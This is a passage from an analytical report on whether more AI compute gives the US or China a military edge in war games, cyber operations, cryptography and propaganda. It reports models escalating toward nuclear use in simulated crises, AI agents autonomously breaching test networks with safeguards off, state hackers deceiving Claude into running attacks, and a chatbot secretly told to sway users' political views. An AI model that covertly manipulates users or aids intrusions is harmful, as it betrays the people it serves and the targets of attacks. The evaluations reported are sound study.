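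The comparison with people is stranger, because ten thousand scenarios in 48 hours is one every 17 seconds, and unless the human team was very large, it can't have thought much about any of them. The reported speed is no evidence that the assessments were correct or that PLA units use the system. But Chinese officers have little experience of war, so they may gain more from good simulated practice than American officers would.

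### When the simulated enemy is wrong

More runs reduce random error. They do nothing about a false assumption that every run shares. Suppose a plan needs two missiles to hit a ship, and planners believe its defences will stop 30% of the missiles when they will really stop 60%. If each missile gets through or fails independently, the chances of success are:

| Missiles fired | If defences stop 30% | If defences stop 60% |
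|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92% | 52% |
| 6 | 99% | 77% |
| 8 | over 99% | 89% |

Ten thousand runs on the false assumption would estimate the success of a four-missile attack at 92%, give or take a fraction of a percentage point, when the true figure was 52%. A million runs would shrink the margin of error but leave the estimate about 40 points too high. The safer plan uses twice as many missiles, which a force with low stocks may not be able to spare.

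Extra runs are more useful if planners use them to test different assumptions. They could simulate the attack with defences that stop anywhere from 10% to 90% of the missiles, then choose a plan that works tolerably well across that range. The number of runs grows quickly when many things are uncertain. Five unknowns with ten possible values each make 100,000 combinations, and running each one 1,000 times takes 100 million runs. A compute lead would help planners most in cases like this, although they can often learn nearly as much from a few thousand well-chosen combinations.

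The enemy's decisions are harder to vary in a war game than its missile defences, because nobody can quantify how Xi Jinping would react to losing an aircraft carrier. Language models offer a way to generate such decisions, and several researchers have tested how the models behave in simulated crises.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them on a scale up to 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions.

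In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts were off by an average of only 85 points. With deadlines, GPT-5.2's median peak escalation rose from 175, around the level of nuclear posturing, to 900, beyond a threat of strategic nuclear strikes. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of its eight games with deadlines. In one of those wins, Claude was well ahead on turn 11 of 12, mistook GPT-5.2's earlier restraint for weakness, and lost.

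No model in any of the games chose one of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use such models to study how a war might end. If planners ask whether a blockade would lead China to settle, and the model playing China never concedes, even 10,000 games will produce no settlements, whatever the real Chinese government would do.

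Payne's sample is small, and the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the effect of the deadlines is hard to isolate. The models tested are also well behind today's best. *War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen* (Schneider and McSpadden, 2026) discusses a tendency for models to escalate when the stakes are open-ended, which doesn't fit very well with GPT-5.2's passivity in Payne's open-ended games. "Open-ended" may mean different things in the two cases, but small changes in a scenario do seem to matter a lot.

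Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues got a similar result in a much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). They gave eight models 151 scenarios, with different countries and framings, and asked every question five times with the options in random order, collecting about 380,000 answers. On questions about escalation, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use most often when they were advising North Korea. The language of a prompt can also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

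Some of this variation is harmless, since real leaders are unpredictable too, and more runs can average out the noise within one model. But more runs don't help a planner choose between models. The share of answers with a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both made by Chinese companies. A planner who picked a Chinese model to play China could therefore get a cautious enemy or an aggressive one. The scenarios had no correct answers, so planners can't use the benchmark to tell which model, if any, responds as China's leaders would.

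In an earlier experiment, in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were much more aggressive than the experts and couldn't represent meaningful differences between opponents. An American staff that used such a model to play China might prepare for a more reckless enemy than it would face, and strike earlier than it should.

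Payne's games also give an idea of how much computing language-model war games need. The models wrote about 780,000 words in 21 games, or 37,000 words a game. At 1,000 tokens a second per chip, and counting only what the models write, 56 chips could play 100,000 such games in a day. The PLA laboratory's sixteen chips would need three and a half days. Playing all 100 million runs in a day would take about 56,000 chips, which is nearly 3% of China's estimated national stock but less than half a per cent of America's. So a seven-to-one lead would matter very little to a staff that wanted 100,000 games a day, though it would matter to one that wanted 100 million.

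### Data and judgment

Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, offered a general explanation for these limits in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They argue that AI makes prediction easier, where prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a tank. This makes data and judgment about what the predictions are for more valuable, much as people buy more cream when coffee gets cheaper. A model can estimate that an attack has a 70% chance of sinking a ship and a 5% chance of killing civilians, but somebody still has to decide whether that is acceptable.

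Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to do best where data are plentiful and people agree on the goal, as in much logistics work, and worst in strategy, where there are few past cases to learn from and people disagree about the goals. An enemy will also try to make the data less useful by hiding its forces, feeding in false information or doing something new.

This fits DASH-3 well. The 20-page briefing contained the commander's intent and spreadsheets with the odds that each missile or jammer would defeat a given target. The Air Force had supplied the judgment and the data before the contest began, and the tools did the rest very well. In a war with China, planners would have to guess those odds until the first weeks of fighting.

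Eliahu Niewood, the Air Force's head of studies and analysis, said on 30 November 2026 that the service plans to use AI for both sides in its war games but doesn't really know how to include the fog of war, even for American forces. Building AI "personas" of commanders might help. Niewood also warned that adversaries "may think differently than we do" (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*).

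China may even have better data about its enemy than the United States does. The PLA has watched American forces fight for decades, in the Gulf, the Balkans, Afghanistan and now Iran, so Chinese modellers have a long record of how American commanders behave. American modellers have only exercises, intelligence reports and doctrine, and the doctrine may describe how the PLA hopes to fight more than how it would. China's lack of combat data about its own forces partly offsets this advantage, since a simulation has to model both sides.

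Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before ChatGPT. Today's models can interpret vague instructions, point out that two goals conflict, and ask what a commander wants, which looks like judgment. They can also invent plausible enemies that nobody on the staff had considered. These abilities probably weaken Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument as it applies to routine staff work, where a tired major's judgment isn't always better than a model's. They weaken it less for decisions about how much risk to run over Taiwan, because a model's answer is useful only to the extent that it matches what a president or a party leader would accept.

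Computing could become more useful once fighting begins, because each battle would supply new data on missile defences, jamming and how enemy commanders react. After a surprise, the side with more computing could test more explanations overnight. It would still need accurate reports of what happened, and both sides may lack them in the first days of a naval war.

### Designing weapons

Armed forces have relied on the largest computers for weapons design longer than for any other purpose. One of the first jobs for ENIAC, an early American electronic computer, was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb in 1945. The United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992 and has since depended on simulation to check that its warheads still work. This is the main job of El Capitan, a supercomputer with more than 40,000 processors at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California.

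More computing helps here because the laws of physics are fixed, whereas people can change sides or deceive each other. Engineers can check a simulation against old test data, then use a finer grid or longer runs to make it more accurate. They can do the same for the airflow around a hypersonic missile or the radar reflection of an aircraft. But a lead in AI chips is only a rough guide to a lead in this kind of computing. Many of these simulations need high-precision 64-bit arithmetic, and Nvidia's B300, built for AI, is much slower at it than the older H100.

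## Whether more compute gives an advantage in cyber operations

Cyber operations may be the most direct way to turn compute into military results, because the attacker's tools and the target are both software. In 2026 tests, AI models broke into well-protected simulated networks for a few hundred dollars. At that price, a chip shortage would hardly stop either country from mounting such attacks. Having the newest model seems to matter more than having the most chips, and an opponent that repairs its networks quickly can remove much of either advantage.

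### Better models and longer searches

An attacker usually gets into one machine through a software flaw or a stolen password, then moves to others until it can copy data or break something. A flaw unknown to the software's maker is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. Once the maker releases a fix, called a patch, attackers can use the flaw only on machines whose owners haven't installed it.

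A larger training run can produce a model that finds flaws earlier models miss. More compute for inference lets a model work longer on one target or many copies work on different targets at once.

If two countries have equally good models, the one with more compute to run them will mostly find the same flaws sooner. Suppose a program contains 100 hidden flaws, and one country's AI agents have a 10% chance of finding any given flaw each day. A rival with the same model and seven times the compute can do a week's worth of that searching in one day.

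| Days of searching | Found by the country with less compute | Found by the country with more | Known only to the country with more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 52 | 47 |
| 7 | 52 | 99 | 48 |
| 14 | 77 | 100 | 23 |
| 30 | 96 | 100 | 4 |

After a month the lead is nearly gone, though new code would introduce new flaws and partly restore it. But if 20 of the flaws are so subtle that only a better model can detect them, the country without that model won't find them no matter how long it searches.

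### Tests on simulated networks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures these effects on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks for practicing attacks. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. One range imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to take over. AISI has given two estimates of how long this would take a human expert, 14 hours and 20 hours. The researchers limited each model to a fixed number of tokens and counted the steps it completed.

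Newer models did much better with the same number of tokens. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. More tokens also helped. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps with 100 million tokens, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview, from April, averaged 22 steps with 100 million tokens and completed the whole attack in three of its ten attempts.

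Using a model about two months newer therefore added roughly as many steps as using ten times the tokens. The comparison somewhat overstates the newer model's advantage, because a larger model uses more compute for each token. It also doesn't isolate the effect of a larger training run, since developers improve their data and methods at the same time. Mythos Preview was also an unusually big jump. AISI had estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could do reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Even at the old rate, a lead of six to nine months would let a model do tasks roughly two and a half to four times as long.

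Extra inference compute improves results on cyber tasks, but with diminishing returns. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. At that rate, using seven times as many tokens would add about 15 points, and adding another 15 would take seven times as many again. Past some budget, the number of tokens used per success starts to rise, because the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong.

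These budgets are also cheap. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. A country with a seventh of its rival's chips could still give each attempt as many tokens as would help, and would run short only if it wanted to make an enormous number of attempts.

### A harder network

The company network in those tests was weakly defended, and its designers had planted a way in. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no planted route. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

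Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the costs.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with several hundred more attempts, but its record gives little reason to expect that. The newest model also completed the task at about 40% of its predecessor's cost, so better training reduced the inference needed.

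The results probably overstate what the models could do to a real military network. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which would limit ordinary customers much more than a government with its own copy. A setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and no security team was watching the test network, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

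The missing security team is the more important gap, because defenders would have 15 hours to notice an intrusion that takes that long. If they had a 5% chance of catching the intruder each hour, GPT-6.2 Astra would finish its median run undetected about 45% of the time and GPT-6 Astra about 11%. The 5% figure is invented, but a faster model should gain more from its speed on a guarded network than on an unguarded one. Letting a slow model run longer could even hurt its chances, since it would have more time to set off an alarm.

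Neither country would need many chips for attacks like this. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, an attack costing $168 would take 84 hours on one chip. One per cent of China's estimated stock of AI chips could run about 5,700 such attacks a day, and one per cent of an American stock seven times as large could run about 40,000. Both numbers probably exceed the number of enemy networks worth attacking in a war over Taiwan. A broad search for zero-days in all the software those networks use could use far more computing power, and a sevenfold lead would help more there.

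### How long a lead in models lasts

No published Chinese model has yet matched the Zero Energy result, but one may soon. AISI found that open-weight models trail closed models on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI had matched Anthropic's June model on three new ranges. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. Neither model could complete AISI's hardest range.

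If the gap stays at four to seven months, the PLA will be able to download something as good as GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. The PLA seems to want such tools. CSET found that one unit asked in March 2025 for a practice network that would work with DeepSeek's models. China's developers might take longer if Washington's November measures against chip smuggling and distillation work.

Some Chinese models are also very cheap to run. A 100-million-token attempt on the 32-step network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The 70-fold difference between Opus and DeepSeek is much larger than the sevenfold difference in compute between the United States and China. Prices are only a rough guide to the compute used, because companies set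 their own profit margins, and a low price doesn't help if the run gets stuck halfway. Against easier targets, though, a country with fewer chips could match its rival's number of attempts by using a model that needs less compute for each one.

A Chinese group has also used American compute directly. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it linked with high confidence to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The hackers told the model that they worked for a security company and were testing defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. Only a small number of the attacks succeeded. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret findings, so the hackers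 still had to check its work.

The group didn't need to smuggle any chips, because Anthropic's service supplied the model and the computing power to run it. This kind of access is less dependable than owning data centres. Anthropic noticed the activity in September 2025, investigated it for about ten days and banned the accounts. In a war, Washington would try to cut off every Chinese user, though hackers could still go through front companies in other countries. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has found attackers using cheap open models and buying access to AI models from illegal resellers.

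### The weaknesses found in encryption

Strong evidence for the value of having the best model came on 5 December 2026, although most of the details are secret. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics, so ordinary software patches can't remove them. The companies told the US government about the weaknesses and have withheld their methods and the dates of the discoveries.

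They didn't name the affected algorithms, but they recommend moving to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Those algorithms mainly replace *public-key* methods, which let strangers agree on a secret key and let a device check who wrote a message or a software update. The weaknesses are therefore probably in public-key methods. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, neither the companies nor the government has explained whether the findings weaken the algorithms or break them completely.

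On 2 December the NSA (2026), the US agency that breaks codes and protects secret networks, told operators of national security systems to speed up the change. It and two other US bodies said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in use. He expected the threat to remain "the domain of national security", out of criminals' reach, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

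If only one government knew of such a weakness and could exploit it, it might read an enemy's orders or forge the digital signature a machine checks before trusting an update. It could also read old messages. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted traffic in the hope of decrypting it later. Disclosure would make the discovery less valuable but not worthless, because changing algorithms protects only new messages. It isn't publicly known how much of this the weaknesses allow.

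The discovery may not remain exclusive for long. Two American companies found weaknesses separately, and a third developer could presumably do the same. Chinese researchers also learned from the announcements that there was something to find. But both American companies have far more compute than any Chinese rival, so their success doesn't prove that a Chinese company could repeat it soon. If Chinese models stay six to nine months behind, Chinese developers might be able to do similar work in 2027.

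That would be well before the United States has replaced its old algorithms. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that an executive order moved the federal deadline for completing the switch from 2035 to 2030. New equipment for national security systems must use the new algorithms from 1 January 2027, but equipment already in service can be harder to fix. The NSA notes that some code that verifies a device's basic software is difficult to change during the device's life, so the owner may have to replace the hardware.

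Keeping the weaknesses secret for use against China would therefore have been a gamble. The United States would have had a few months, perhaps a year, to exploit them, followed by several years in which China might exploit them against American systems. By urging everyone to switch, Washington gave up part of its offensive advantage to protect itself, since Chinese engineers can follow the same advice. Whichever country replaces its vulnerable equipment first will gain more from the episode, even if the other has more compute.

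There is some doubt about the replacements too. A few days before the joint statement, Anthropic published theoretical weaknesses in the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The work gives no practical way to break them and is unrelated to the secret findings. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes AI-assisted attacks, published earlier, in July, on a proposed signature scheme and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thinks the timing is fortunate because AI can test the new algorithms while the world is still choosing them. The doubt about the replacements gives militaries a reason to prefer equipment whose algorithms they can change again.

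### Getting in before the war

A state that wants to disrupt an enemy's power or communications on the first day of a war usually needs to be inside the networks already. In February 2024 American security agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States and its territories, including Guam. It had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies saw little intelligence value in many of the targets and concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis or war. China denies involvement.

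Some of this access therefore dates from 2019 or earlier, before useful language models existed. The hackers relied mainly on stolen accounts and tools already in the networks, which made them hard to distinguish from staff. They needed patience and skilled people but almost no AI compute. A country that gained a large compute lead in 2027 would still have to find and remove intruders who had arrived long before.

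More compute might let a state keep access to thousands of networks at once, with an AI agent checking each one and looking for a new way in when the owner closes the old one. More compute could also help the defender, because an agent can read far more login records than a security team can. The defender also has the advantage of knowing what its network should look like.

To cause a blackout, an attacker who has broken into a power company's network must also understand its industrial equipment, which differs from site to site. On AISI's second range, a simulated industrial control system, the best models up to February 2026 completed an average of only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps. Mythos Preview also failed to complete the range in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test provided little evidence of its skill with the machinery. Later models have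 improved so much on company networks that these results may already be out of date.

The effects of a successful attack may be brief. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within about six hours, largely by operating switches by hand. In February 2022 Russia disabled thousands of satellite modems, including some the Ukrainian military relied on, about an hour before its main invasion, but its forces still failed to take Kyiv.

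Even a few hours of disruption can matter if the attacker times it well. An outage at Guam's port as Chinese troops boarded their ships might delay American supplies by a day or two, when a delay would hurt most. China would probably choose when the war began, so it could hold its access to American networks in reserve and use it all at once, while the United States would more likely be responding. This favours the side that prepared its attack, which may not be the side with more compute.

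### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders can use the same models to find their own flaws before attackers do. In a two-week exercise, AISI used leading models to search a test copy of its research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. Software makers are doing this on a much larger scale. According to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that large companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. He also said that the developers of Linux, which runs on most of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand in a month.

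The difficulty is getting those patches onto machines. An attacker can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Suppose finding the flaw takes one day for a country with plenty of compute and seven days for a country with a seventh as much. If the network's owner installs the patch after 30 days, the first country has 29 days to attack and the second has 23. If the owner installs it after three days, the first country has two days and the second has none.

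In this example, the sevenfold compute lead gives the attacker six extra days against a defender that patches slowly, while faster patching takes away 27 days. The lead still matters against the fast defender, because only the country with more compute gets in. This is consistent with the Zero Energy results, in which the newest models outperformed an older one on a well-secured network.

Dave Chismon, also of the NCSC, argued in September that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker may lose nothing if its agent crashes an enemy server, but a defender's agent that crashes a server on its own side can stop a hospital or a headquarters from working.

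Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defence, warned in DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026) that an AI agent might cut the radio of an infantryman under fire by changing a setting that nobody understands. He therefore won't allow agents on the network unless their operators know what they are doing. This rule is sensible, but it makes the speed of American cyber defence depend on trained people as well as chips.

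Stanton also said that for three decades the Pentagon had put off maintaining its systems in a way it would never have accepted for a tank or a ship. The number of zero-days has grown about tenfold, and AI lets attackers combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, so security teams can no longer safely leave minor flaws for later while they concentrate on critical ones. Stanton now wants operators to stop deferring patches and upgrades, and the US Army has set up a task force to build agents that hunt for intruders on the Pentagon's networks.

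There is no comparable public account of the PLA's networks. American planners can't assume that the PLA patches either faster or slower than the Pentagon. China's top intelligence official has warned about American AI models, so the Chinese government presumably worries about its own defences too.

Evidence from attacks in 2026 mostly supports the importance of patching. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Through September, software makers issued patches at record rates, but attacks did not rise comparably. By late November the NCSC was seeing a "marked rise" in attacks that used AI, but the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with already widely available tools. Organisations that had fixed those weaknesses would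 have stopped many of these attacks, even without a better model than the attacker's.

But these were only the attacks that victims noticed and reported. A state that used its best model to find a valuable zero-day would save it for an important target and try to avoid detection, so the public record probably understates what a lead in models can do. The evidence suggests that the country that patches faster has the advantage on the many ordinary networks a war would depend on, such as ports, railways and suppliers, and that a better model gives an advantage against a few well-defended military networks, as long as the country using it attacks before the other side catches up or fixes the flaw.

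## Whether more compute gives an advantage in propaganda

A compute lead would probably help less with propaganda than with cyber operations. Training a model with ten times the compute makes it only slightly more persuasive, and adjusting an older model can help more while using little compute. Generating text also takes so little compute that China could have a model hold a long conversation with every adult in Taiwan. Getting those adults to take part is much harder, and more chips don't help much with that.

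More compute could give a propagandist more persuasive models, more messages, or better targeting, which means choosing whom to address and adapting the argument to them. Experiments have measured persuasiveness better than the other two. Much of the evidence on volume and targeting comes from real campaigns, where it is hard to tell what worked.

### Larger models and short messages

In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger models write more persuasive text. They had 24 models write 720 messages of roughly 150 to 250 words on ten American political issues, then asked 25,982 American adults for their views. Before answering, some people read a message by a model, some read one by a human researcher, and a control group read nothing.

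A message from a model of average size, about 38 billion parameters, moved opinion 5.8 percentage points towards the position it argued for. On the fitted curve, each tenfold increase in model size added about 2.9 points. But in direct comparisons, the best models of the time, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than a Chinese model with 7 billion parameters, which can run on a good gaming computer. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers.

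The larger models seem to have done better mainly because they wrote coherently, stayed on topic and argued for the right side. The best models already did this perfectly in 2024, so making them larger might add very little. Hackenburg and colleagues hadn't planned that part of the analysis in advance, and their experiment covered only one-way messages, such as leaflets or social media posts.

### Conversations and cheap tuning

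AI models persuade people more in conversation than with a single message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which tried to change their minds over an average of seven turns and nine minutes. These conversations moved opinion 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message from the same model. About 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

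The experiments also allow a comparison between extra compute and other ways to make a model more persuasive.

| Change | Extra movement in opinion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.6 |
| A hundred times the training compute | 3.2 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive of 12 replies, for open-weight models | 2.3 |
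| Adapting the argument to the individual | 0.4 |

By this estimate, a sevenfold lead in compute would add about 1.3 points even if all of it went into training one model, which is less than the gain from adding a sentence to the model's instructions.

Hackenburg and colleagues chose between replies using a second model, which they trained on 56,283 conversations to predict what would change a person's mind. This raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Writing twelve replies with the small model takes about as much computing as writing one with a 96-billion-parameter model, so the method still takes fairly little computing.

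But the second model was a version of GPT-4o, so the small model didn't catch up entirely on its own. China could now use one of its own open-weight models instead, since several are better than GPT-4o was. It would also need to hold conversations with people and measure their opinions before and after. At an assumed £2 each, 56,283 conversations would cost about £113,000, which either government could afford. But China would have to find Taiwanese or American participants without revealing who was paying.

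The best argument that a computing lead helps comes from the two versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI's own tuning produced the 3.5-point difference between them, and nobody outside the company knows how much computing or experimentation that took. Choosing between replies added only about 0.6 points to commercial models, so tuning that takes little computing may help an old model catch up without helping the best ones much. A country with better tuning methods could therefore keep an advantage, but only of a few points.

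The models that made the most factual claims changed the most minds, and they also tended to make more false claims. But telling one model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive, so a government that doesn't care about the truth would gain little from telling its models to lie.

### AI against professional persuaders

AI has a large advantage over people in persuasion, even if a lead over another country's AI is worth little. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with several groups of humans in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The models moved opinion 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.6 more than the best performers in a persuasion tournament, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite debaters. The debaters, who included four world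 champions, had chosen the issues themselves and been paid for about eight hours of preparation.

The models' main advantage was volume. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against the AI that beat them.

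A country doesn't need many chips to get this advantage. At 1,000 tokens a second, one chip could write a 294-word reply in less than half a second, and the reader would take about a minute to read it. A thousand more chips would allow more conversations at once, but they wouldn't make each conversation more persuasive.

AI also persuaded people to act. In the last experiment, each participant could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and canvassers by 7 pence, compared with a conversation about something else. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the opinion experiments again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Propaganda about Taiwan would therefore probably work best in the weeks around a decision, such as whether the United States should send its navy.

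### When people don't want to talk politics

In most of these experiments, researchers paid people to have a persuasive conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups for another eight weeks.

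One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against the user's view.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about one percentage point (margin of error −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. These figures count people who switched sides on a yes-or-no question, so they aren't directly comparable with the shifts on a 100-point scale in the earlier experiments. On a broader scale of opinion, the open conversation had about ten times the effect of the hidden campaign.

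The hidden campaign failed partly because the chatbot seldom raised the subject. After five weeks only a third of the group had encountered it, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page. Even then, 40% never heard any of the campaign's arguments. The arguments had little more effect on those who did, probably because a brief aside is much less persuasive than a whole conversation. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings for the subject heard the arguments more than twice as often as those whose chats offered the fewest, but changed their minds no more.

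Users of the persuasive chatbot were also slightly more likely than the ordinary chatbot's users to think that their chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A more forceful campaign might persuade more people but would also drive more users away.

This experiment is most relevant to a government that controls a popular chatbot, as Beijing might if it gave secret orders to a Chinese AI company. The experiment covered one domestic policy in peacetime. Conversations about the war in Iran made up only 0.7% of the total, but during an invasion people in Taiwan would presumably ask about little else, giving a biased chatbot many more chances to influence them.

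In a separate test of open persuasion, Velez and colleagues found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations and the American model Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82. The margins of error overlap, so some of this difference may be due to chance. Even if all of it is real, the Chinese model had more than two-thirds of the American model's effect.

### How many chips a campaign needs

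Suppose China wanted to use a language model to have one full conversation with each of Taiwan's roughly 20 million adults. If each conversation had six or seven replies of 294 words, the model would generate about 2,500 tokens per person, or 50 billion in total. If each chip generated 1,000 tokens a second, fewer than 600 chips could do this in a day. Generating twelve versions of every reply would take about 7,000 chips, less than half a per cent of China's estimated stock.

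Personalized videos, though, could take a lot of computing. If a one-minute video took one chip an hour to make, 20 million of them would occupy about 830,000 chips for a day, which is over 40% of China's stock but only about 7% of America's. A computing lead would matter for such a campaign if the videos had to go out within days. But a single forged video of Taiwan's president surrendering would need very little computing, and it could reach the same people if they shared it.

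Access to the audience limits text campaigns much more than chips do. If one adult in a hundred has a conversation that moves their opinion by 10 points, average opinion across the country moves by 0.1 points. The extra 1.3 points from a sevenfold compute lead would raise this to 0.113, while reaching two adults in a hundred would raise it to 0.2. To reach more adults, a propagandist needs accounts that platforms don't delete and people willing to reply.

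The United States would find it especially hard to reach people in China. China blocks Facebook, X and YouTube, and its censors can delete posts on the platforms that Chinese people use. Even if American models wrote excellent messages, their Chinese audience would never see most of them. Chinese propagandists can at least open accounts on American platforms, though the companies that own the platforms can close those accounts.

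### What the PLA wants

The PLA uses the term *cognitive domain operations* for its efforts to shape what enemies believe and decide. According to Probasco and colleagues, Chinese military writers want to use these operations to lower public morale, divide societies and influence leaders, in peacetime as well as war. As part of them, China posts online and also uses air and naval drills around Taiwan, along with messages about the drills, to convince people there that resistance is hopeless.

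The PLA's procurement requests show what software it wants for propaganda. In one, the PLA asked for a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, with tools to replace people's faces and generate false scenes. In another, it asked for language models to study the online traces of possible targets. In a third, it asked for a platform to map people's social circles and simulate how information and opinions spread through them. Like the PLA's other requests, these don't establish that the systems worked.

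GoLaxy, a Beijing company with links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, appears to have gone further. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described leaked company documents about a system that gathers social media data, builds profiles of individuals and writes posts tailored to them for fake accounts. The system used a DeepSeek model. The documents described work aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan, and the company had collected information on at least 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied running such campaigns. The company's documents may exaggerate what the system can do, and they are not evidence that it changed anyone's opinion.

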